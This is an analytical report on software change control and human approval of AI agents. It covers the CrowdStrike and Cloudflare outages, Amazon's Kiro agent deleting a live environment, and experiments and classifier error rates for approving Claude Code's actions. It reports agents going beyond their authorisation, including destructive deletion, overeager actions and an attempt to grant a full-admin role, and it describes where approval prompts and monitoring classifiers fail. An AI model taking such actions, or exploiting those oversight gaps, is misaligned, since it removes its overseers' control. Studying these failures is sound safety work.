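A slower release would almost certainly have limited the damage, because the crash came soon after the update arrived and didn't require an unusual machine. If the first stage had reached 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A first stage on CrowdStrike's own computers might have spared all customers. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled 7,000 flights, alleges in a lawsuit that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. According to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*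 (2025), a judge in Georgia let Delta try to prove gross negligence but did not rule on whether the allegation is true.

Staged release works only if the monitors measure the right thing. A crashed computer may be unable to report an error, so the monitors would also need to detect computers that have stopped reporting.

### A permission change at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and filtering out attacks. One of its products, Bot Management, scores each request to a website according to how likely it is to come from a bot. On 18 November 2025 a change to a database stopped much of the network's traffic. Cloudflare (2025) published its account the same day:

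1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access rights on a group of database servers. Users could already reach certain underlying tables indirectly. The change made this access explicit, so that the database could apply limits and permissions to each user separately.
2. As a result, the underlying tables now appeared in the database's own listings. The program that built a data file for Bot Management requested a list of columns without specifying which database it meant, and it began to receive duplicates.
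3. The program treated each row as a "feature", a trait that the bot-scoring model uses. The file outgrew the software's limit of 200 features.
4. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine in the network. On the newer version of its traffic software, the code had no way of handling an oversized file, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, which meant that websites set to block bots could turn away real people.

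The 200-feature limit was a kind of automated check, and it detected that the file was too big. The damage occurred because the software then stopped serving traffic, when it could have ignored the new file and continued with the old one.

The failure was harder to understand because engineers were introducing the database change gradually. The program rebuilt the file every five minutes, and the file was bad only if the request ran on a server that already had the new rights. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, and the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence.

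An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers didn't stop the bad files until 14:24. They then sent out an old copy and restarted the traffic software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything worked again at 17:06. The published timeline doesn't list a reversal of the access change.

### Who might have questioned the access change

A board would probably have approved this change too, though this is again a judgement. The change request would have described a gradual rollout that made the database more secure and gave users no data they couldn't already reach. A board that asked only whether users should have this access would have rightly said yes. The harm came from how a program behaved once it had wider access. To predict it, a board member would have needed to know that another team's query left out the database name, that the result went into a file, and that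 the file had a size limit. Somebody at Cloudflare probably knew each of these facts, but probably nobody in the meeting would have put them together.

The board would have had a better chance of preventing the outage by telling other teams about the change. If every team that used the database had heard that more tables were about to appear in its listings, an engineer on the bot team might have checked the request. A shared record of changes could also have shortened the outage, because it would have shown the database change 23 minutes before customers saw the first errors. Cloudflare has since introduced a company-wide changelog and moved all its teams onto one system for coordinating maintenance. These tools do the coordinating that DORA recommends for boards, but without a meeting.

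A colleague reviewing the access change would have seen correct settings. Someone reviewing the traffic software when it was written might have objected to the unhandled error, since noticing it requires no knowledge of the database. Cloudflare now forbids the coding shortcut responsible, and an AI reviewer flags code that breaks the rule. The company says the rule would have stopped the faulty code from being merged, which is probably right, but it wrote the rule with the outage in mind.

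Rolling out the access change even more slowly would have helped little unless somebody was watching its effect on the file, because it would mostly have prolonged the period in which good and bad files alternated. Releasing the file itself in stages would probably have confined the failure to a small share of traffic. Cloudflare's recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), explains that new software already had to pass several gates and was automatically reversed if something went wrong, while configuration could reach the whole network in seconds. By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a system that applies the same stages to configuration, and its machines now keep using the last good file if they can't read a new one.

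### Changes that skip the checks

In both outages, the company treated the harmful file as data, which it checked less strictly than code. The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) quotes Meyers as saying that content updates "had not previously been treated as code". A similar exemption had already contributed to a Cloudflare outage in July 2019, when a new firewall rule took down the company's network. Willison (2019) notes that such rules skipped most of the usual staged rollout so that Cloudflare could respond quickly to new vulnerabilities.

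Cloudflare had another outage 17 days after the November one. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually releasing protection against a newly discovered vulnerability when they found that an internal testing tool didn't work with it. The tool had no effect on customers, so they turned it off with a switch that took effect worldwide within seconds. This triggered an error that had been in the code for years, and websites carrying about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes. The engineers had followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the switch on this type of rule before. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), the incident researcher Lorin Hochstein still favours such switches, because every system eventually does something unexpected and engineers need ways to respond.

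Many changes like these would never reach a board, because they would count as standard changes under ITIL. In the FCA's sample, changes other than major ones caused about four-fifths of the incidents because there were so many of them. Sending every routine change to a board would bring back the delays that DORA found. It would take less effort to review the exemptions periodically, asking which kinds of change skip the checks and how much damage the worst of them could do. Cloudflare now says that it rarely needs to change its whole network almost instantly.

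Closing an exemption is risky too. *Code Orange* included replacing manual steps with automated ones, and in February 2026 one of the replacements caused another outage. A new program was supposed to request the list of customers' internet addresses awaiting deletion, but because of a mistake in the request it received all customers' addresses and began deleting them (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The code had passed review and testing, but both had concentrated on the steps a customer would take, not on a program acting alone. The program worked through the list gradually, so engineers could stop it after it had withdrawn a quarter of the address blocks that customers had brought to the network.

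### What a post-mortem can prove

A post-mortem is good evidence of how a failure happened, because the company that wrote it has the code and the logs. Outsiders can sometimes check part of the account, as Microsoft did when it published its own analysis of the CrowdStrike crashes.

The details are less reliable. Cloudflare's first account of the November outage gives the start as both 11:20 and 11:28. Either time means traffic was disrupted for about three hours, but *Code Orange* puts it at two hours and ten minutes. According to the first account, the file doubled in size and the software normally used about 60 features. Doubling 60 gives 120, well short of the 200 limit, so either the number of features more than tripled or one of the figures is wrong.

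Cloudflare also changed its description of the trigger. It first blamed the change to database permissions, but *Code Orange* calls the trigger an automatic update to the bot classifier. Both descriptions are accurate, because the permissions change led to the update. However, someone who read only the later version would learn to release files in stages and might never think about database permissions.

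Experts can also draw different lessons from the same account. Hochstein, in Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025), describes the November failure as a case of "saturation", in which a system reaches one of its limits. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, in *CloudFlare outage* (2025), blames the lack of software contracts, which are explicit statements of what each piece of code requires and guarantees. Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare* observes that the company describes many ways of controlling its system but few ways of getting feedback from it. These readings are compatible, because several things had to go wrong to cause the outage, and fixing any one of them might have prevented it.

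Neither outage shows how often gates fail. Both are well known because the checks failed so badly and the companies were unusually open about it. Elezea's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) quotes Hochstein, who says that companies generally disclose less because detail invites criticism. At 10 to 12 content updates a day, CrowdStrike would release about 4,000 a year, so one disastrous update would barely raise its change failure rate. Calculating its validator's recall, as Microsoft and Meta did for their gates, would also require knowing how many bad updates the validator had stopped.

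## Amazon's sign-off rules and the growing volume of AI-written changes

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare responded to their outages mainly by extending automated checks and staged releases, while Amazon responded to a December 2025 outage partly by adding human approval. News reports in March 2026 said Amazon had introduced a wider sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denies. Meanwhile, AI tools were multiplying the number of changes, so reviewers who could catch a dangerous change might no longer have time to look for it.

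### The Kiro outage

Kiro is an Amazon coding agent that can make changes itself as well as suggest them. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live AWS system in mid-December. According to The Decoder, which summarised the story, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (roughly, the servers and settings a service runs on). A 13-hour outage followed.

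Amazon replied that the cause was a "misconfigured role", not AI. In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or with someone making the change by hand. This is correct but incomplete. A role without permission to delete the environment would have stopped both Kiro and a careless engineer, but Amazon doesn't dispute in its post that Kiro deleted the environment, so both accounts of the cause can be true.

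But an agent may attempt drastic actions more often than people do. Suppose engineers with this role would delete a live environment once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent would do so once in 1,000. The same faulty role would then cause ten times as many outages per task when an agent used it. One incident isn't enough to estimate the real rates, but a role that has been safe enough for staff may not be for an agent.

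The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second incident. Several employees told the Financial Times about one involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. The Stack quotes a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false".

Amazon said its new safeguards included "mandatory peer review for production access" but didn't explain the phrase. It could mean that a colleague must approve each change to a live system, in which case a reviewer would have seen the plan to delete the environment and very probably objected. Or it could mean that a colleague must approve the access itself, which for an agent would mean approving its permissions. That review would be harder, because there would be no proposed deletion to object to yet, and a misconfigured role looks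 ordinary unless the reviewer checks each permission in it.

### The March outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). A briefing note seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also said that safeguards for new uses of AI were "not yet fully established" (Ars Technica, 2026, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*). Roytburg reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before staff met to discuss the outages.

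Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, reportedly wrote in an email that more senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement.

In a second post, Amazon said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company also said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

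Yet Amazon did tighten its rules in some way. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a temporary programme covering about 335 critical retail systems, including ordering and payments. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report, quotes Treadwell as promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. The reset is consistent with Amazon's denial if the extra checks applied to every change to those systems, with or without AI. That wouldn't explain the email, but Treadwell may have proposed the sign-off and then dropped it, or the reports may have misdescribed the email.

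If Amazon is right about the causes, closer review of AI-written code would have prevented none of the March outages. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date, but would have reviewed the change only if the rule counted changes made on an AI tool's advice as AI-assisted.

### What happened to review when output doubled

Amazon hasn't published figures on its reviewers' workload, but another company let researchers study its records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged changes per engineer within a year. Developers proposed an average of 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

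To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026, which is less than the full doubling. They are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size. Reviewers have to handle the extra changes whether or not AI caused them.

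Across the company, the number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The table applies the published shares to every 100 changes before the surge.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
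| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed it (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled.

Changes that received a full review also took longer. The time within which 90% of them were finished rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114 hours, and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered because more changes bypassed full review.

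Open-source AI projects provide similar evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with a trace of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it.

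### What reverts miss

Although people read less of the code, He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one). They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that it doesn't rule out other costs. A revert rate is a narrow measure for several reasons:

- **Repairs.** Developers often fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new faults or old ones. They did find that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.
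- **Undiscovered faults.** Nobody reverts a change until somebody notices a problem. A security hole or a slow decline in the quality of the code could go unnoticed for years.
- **Severity.** Like DORA's change failure rate, a revert rate ignores how much harm each failure did.
- **Volume.** If a company makes three times as many changes and the share of reverts stays the same, it has three times as many reverts.

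The measure also doesn't link each revert to the change it undid, so it can't show whether AI-written changes fail more often than others. DORA's change failure rate is broader because it includes failures that a team fixed without a revert.

### Why waiting time rises faster than workload

A simple queue shows what doubling the load does to waiting times. Assume one reviewer takes changes in order of arrival, changes arrive at random, and review times vary widely around an average (formally, they follow an exponential distribution). The average time a change waits before its review starts is:

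Average wait = average review time × load ÷ (1 − load)

Load is the share of the reviewer's available time spent on reviews. The waits below are in working time and assume that a review takes 30 minutes on average.

| Load | Load ÷ (1 − load) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 20 minutes |
| 60% | 1.5 | 45 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 2 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 hours |

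When reviews go from taking up 40% of a reviewer's time to 80%, the work doubles but the wait becomes six times as long. At 40%, the reviewer is free most of the time and soon clears a cluster of changes, while at 80% new changes keep arriving before the last cluster is cleared. Waits would be shorter if several reviewers shared a queue, and longer if the reviewer were often in meetings.

If the company then added a sign-off rule that made each review take 25% longer, a reviewer at 80% load would go to 100%, and on average the backlog would keep growing.

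The reviewer can easily reduce the load by reading less carefully. Halving the review time from 30 minutes to 15 brings the load back from 80% to 40% and cuts the average wait from two hours to ten minutes. Every change still has a recorded approval, so managers who only count approvals would see an improvement. He and colleagues found a rise in silent approvals, which we would expect if reviewers were reading less carefully, although some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading.

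### Evidence from surveys and vendors

DORA's 2025 survey linked AI adoption to greater delivery instability, its term for failed changes and unplanned repairs. The survey drew on nearly 5,000 technology professionals, according to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025*, and its main thesis was that AI is an "amplifier" of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. In *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk on the results, Harvey (2026) treats code review as a bottleneck that engineering leaders need to move beyond.

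This finding doesn't contradict the flat revert rate, because DORA asked about more kinds of failure in a much wider range of companies. The finding could still be due to confounding, because teams that adopt AI heavily may also be under the most pressure to release quickly.

JetBrains surveyed developers about CI/CD, the automated building, testing and release of software. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, reports that teams using AI said the volume of changes slowed their reviews and made reliability hard to judge. JetBrains invited people to take part through the blog for TeamCity, the deployment software it sells (*The State of CI/CD 2026 Survey Is Now Open*, 2026), so the respondents probably include many who already care about deployment tools.

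CircleCI sells a service that runs automated builds and tests, so it can analyse its customers' activity directly. Its report, *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), found that AI-driven changes broke more often and took longer to fix, and that the best teams made most of the gains in throughput. However, Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that CircleCI measures throughput by counting pipeline runs, which aren't releases to customers. If its figures for breakages also come from pipeline runs, many of those breakages may be faults that gates caught before release, which would mean more work for developers but not necessarily more outages. CircleCI also has a product to promote, and the report presents "autonomous validation" as the answer to the problem it found.

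Spotify earns most of its money from audio streaming, so it has less to gain from alarming people about deployment. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to the increase by reviewing its quality controls and changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, all of which support automated gates. This shows what one large company thought it needed, but not whether failures fell.

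### A repeated mistake or a sensible stopgap

Amazon's reported rule on senior sign-off appears to respond to failures by adding approvals, which DORA warns against. If most changes at Amazon are AI-assisted, as they were at the company He and colleagues studied, the rule would cover most of what junior and mid-level engineers write. If one senior engineer reviewed the work of four others who each made 44 changes a month, the 176 reviews would take 88 hours at 30 minutes each, or more than half of the senior engineer's working month.

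Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, similarly objects that the earlier peer-review rule relies on the people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. The October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, according to Roytburg, so many of the people laid off may not have been reviewers.

A senior engineer on the same team is a peer, so DORA's findings against external approval aren't direct evidence against this rule. Meta's trial also showed that an extra expert reviewer can add almost no delay, but Meta assigned one only to the riskiest 5% of changes. The reported Amazon rule instead selects changes by whether the author used AI, which is a weak indicator of risk once almost everybody uses it.

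The 90-day reset is easier to defend because it covered a limited set of critical systems and had an end date. Treadwell described it as a temporary measure, and The HR Digest quotes him as promising "more durable solutions, including both deterministic and agentic safeguards". A deterministic safeguard is an ordinary software check that always gives the same answer for the same input, while an agentic one uses an AI agent. Extra human review is a reasonable stopgap while engineers build these safeguards, as long as it covers few enough changes for people to read them properly.

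Fewer outages during the reset would be only weak evidence that it worked. Companies introduce such measures after unusually bad weeks, which tend to be followed by better ones whatever managers do. Slowing changes down also reduces failures simply because there are fewer changes. Amazon would have learned more by starting the new checks on a few of the 335 systems each week, in random order, and comparing the systems that had them with those still waiting.

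Amazon doesn't appear to have published any results from the reset, which should have ended in June 2026, or to have announced whether it lifted the extra checks on time. That month, *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reported that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval of an AI system's actions broken because people are inconsistent. In November, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the company had revised its software engineering guidelines to put results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use. If managers apply that priority, engineers will have less reason to produce more changes than their colleagues can review.

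## How people approve the actions of coding agents

The review rules reported at Amazon mostly concern finished code, which a colleague can read before release. Coding agents also need approval while they work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it prompts the developer to allow or refuse most of these actions before it takes them. Developers answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Their answers are the most direct evidence of how people approve what AI agents do.

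### One action, a category or standing access

People can approve a single action when prompted, approve a category of actions for a session, or make a permission grant. The table gives an example of each decision for the online shop whose agent drafts refunds.

| Decision | Example | What the approver can see | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A clerk allows a £20 refund | The customer, the amount and the complaint | Once the agent has paid the refund |
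| A category for a session | The clerk allows all refunds under £50 this afternoon | The limit, and each refund if the clerk keeps watching | At the end of the session |
| Permission grant | The shop lets the agent issue refunds of up to £50 itself | The limit and the agent's record so far | When somebody withdraws it |

Coding tools can make it hard to distinguish approving a category of commands from granting a lasting permission. A developer who is tired of prompts can save a rule in Claude Code's settings that always allows a certain kind of command. The rule still applies next month, so it is a permission grant, even if the developer only wanted to avoid prompts that afternoon.

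### What a 97% approval rate measures

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. A later post put the figure at 97% by August 2026. Neither post gives the number of prompts or explains the increase. Both figures exclude actions that don't trigger a prompt, such as reading a file, and the many users who have turned prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses prompts.

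Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, though it accepts that most requests are probably safe. As with the FCA's 90% figure for change approval boards, the rate alone can't show whether approvals are high because people don't check or because most requests are safe. If harmful requests are rare, refusing all of them would barely lower the rate.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting a task, which shows that they don't approve everything. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so plans probably deserve more rejections than commands do.

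The approval rate for requests that were actually harmful would decide between the two readings. A company could estimate it by having experts grade a random sample of past prompts without seeing how users had answered. The experts would disagree about some of them. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not scored only 0.52 for agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Anthropic's posts don't include such an estimate, but the company has run an experiment that addresses the same question.

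### Experiments with planted requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve it.

This is strong evidence that people can approve dangerous commands without noticing, but the 13.6% may understate the rate in ordinary work, because the testers were not risking their own code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners in which 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may have read the command and approved it because they thought nothing in a test could do damage. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which would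 make most people more careful.

Two smaller experiments also recorded how people treated harmless requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks for approval to send it to the auditor. Because the recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, a short approval prompt shows no sign of a problem.

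*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 Americans who don't work in the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. In one group, the assistant needed the participant's approval for every action.

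| Experiment | Approvers | Harmful or unrequested actions approved | Other actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 86% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 volunteers | 55% | 92% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences explained | 20 volunteers | 24% | 86% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 40% | 94% |

The rates aren't directly comparable. Some of Yan's unrequested actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Bad requests were also far more common in the two smaller experiments than they are likely to be in real work, which probably kept participants alert. Even so, people in both were much more willing to approve the harmless requests than the bad ones, so approval stopped some bad requests but let others through.

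People also have to notice that something is wrong before they can refuse an action. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested whether 303 participants would notice when an attacker had turned an agent against its user. Across nine scenarios, only 8.6% perceived the deception, and experts were more susceptible in some scenarios.

### Fatigue and uninformative prompts

The usual explanation for careless approval is approval fatigue, which means that people stop reading prompts after enough routine ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

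Anthropic's experiment supports this in part. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. More importantly, fatigue within the session can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command even early on, although some may have brought a habit of approving commands from their own work.

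Approval prompts may also give people too little information. Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description, 43% when they saw the exact details of the action, and 33% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. Reorganising the same facts around the consequence of the action lowered the share to 24%, but with 20 people in each group, that last drop could be due to chance.

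The typical decision took 16 seconds with the short prompt and 33 seconds with the consequences explained. At that rate, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Few people would keep that up, so an organisation that wants informed approvals will have to ask for fewer of them.

Surveys suggest that developers review some requests closely and approve others with little or no review. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim and 21% approve by default. About three-quarters check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading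 passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company with good peer review therefore can't assume that its engineers are careful with approval prompts. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). This may be because they also use agents more, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used them.

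### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's logs to study how people supervise Claude Code over time. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops).

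Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. The data also fit less reassuring explanations. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic adds that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve each action partly because the default settings at the time required it.

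Interruption rates also reflect problems other than safety. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent has misunderstood the task, and 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

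Stepping in works well when the developer can undo the damage, but it is too late once an agent has deleted a production database. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions taken through its public API (the interface other companies' software uses to reach its models) were irreversible. But a Claude model made that estimate from about a million separate actions, and it often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

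Anthropic uses these results to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily improving safety. DORA makes much the same argument about change approval boards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since a coding agent that interrupts people less is easier to sell.

### A classifier in place of the prompt

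Anthropic has since replaced most approval prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier, a language model, decides whether to allow or block an action instead of the user. The agent can read files and edit files inside the project without a check. For most other actions, the classifier compares the proposed command with what the user asked for. It isn't given the agent's own explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision.

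The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the case at more length and may let it through. Anthropic published error rates for both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 by employees | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 | Simulated data leaks missed, out of 1,000 |
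|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Longer reasoning removed nearly all the false alarms, but the classifier then missed more of the dangerous actions. It missed 17% (about 9) of 52 overeager actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 52 actions employees had refused, which would have given a rough idea of how well they were paying attention.

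In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a proposed change but not authorised it to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the classifier treated earlier approval of one action as permission for similar ones.

In the planted-command experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw just a few prompts a day might do better, but Yan's experiment gives little support for that. In one group, a model handled 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to people, including all 7 that went beyond the task. People in that group still approved 46% of those 7, compared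 with 40% in the group that saw all 18 actions. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model assessed how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged auto mode sessions more readily, which would lower the rate of serious harm among them. And in some sessions with manual approval, a saved rule may have allowed the harmful action without prompting the user.

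There is less outside evidence on the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and Yan notes that automated permission systems missed some actions in those tasks that exceeded the user's authority. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but he points to the 11% of commands it missed and asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

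By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The 93% and 97% figures therefore describe a way of working that is no longer the default for new users. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Categories and grants

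Most of this evidence is about approving one action at a time. Yan's experiment is the best test of decisions about categories of action. Its third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, this group blocked fewer of those actions than the group that was asked about every action.

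The "never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions, but they also blocked 11 that the task needed. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private information, although it wouldn't have blocked anything the task required. They couldn't have known that when they set the rule. Someone granting permissions also has to decide about cases they haven't seen.

Developers often give their own agents broad permissions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If those are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Auto mode ignores such rules. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and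 found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions go ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

Individuals made these choices to save themselves trouble, and the studies don't show what happens when a manager reviews and approves an agent's standing access. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a company widened an agent's permissions because staff had approved 97% of its requests, it could be mistaking their inattention for evidence that the agent had performed well.

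In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the assignment because the role went far beyond the request. A person who knew what the role allowed could have made the same comparison.

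## Should a person sign off before an agent's permissions are widened?

Someone who wants AI agents to gain permissions automatically could argue from the evidence on software like this:

1. External approval delays software changes and doesn't lower the share that fail.
2. Widening an agent's permissions alters access rights in a live system, so it is a production change.
3. Requiring a person's approval for it will therefore cause delay and prevent little harm.

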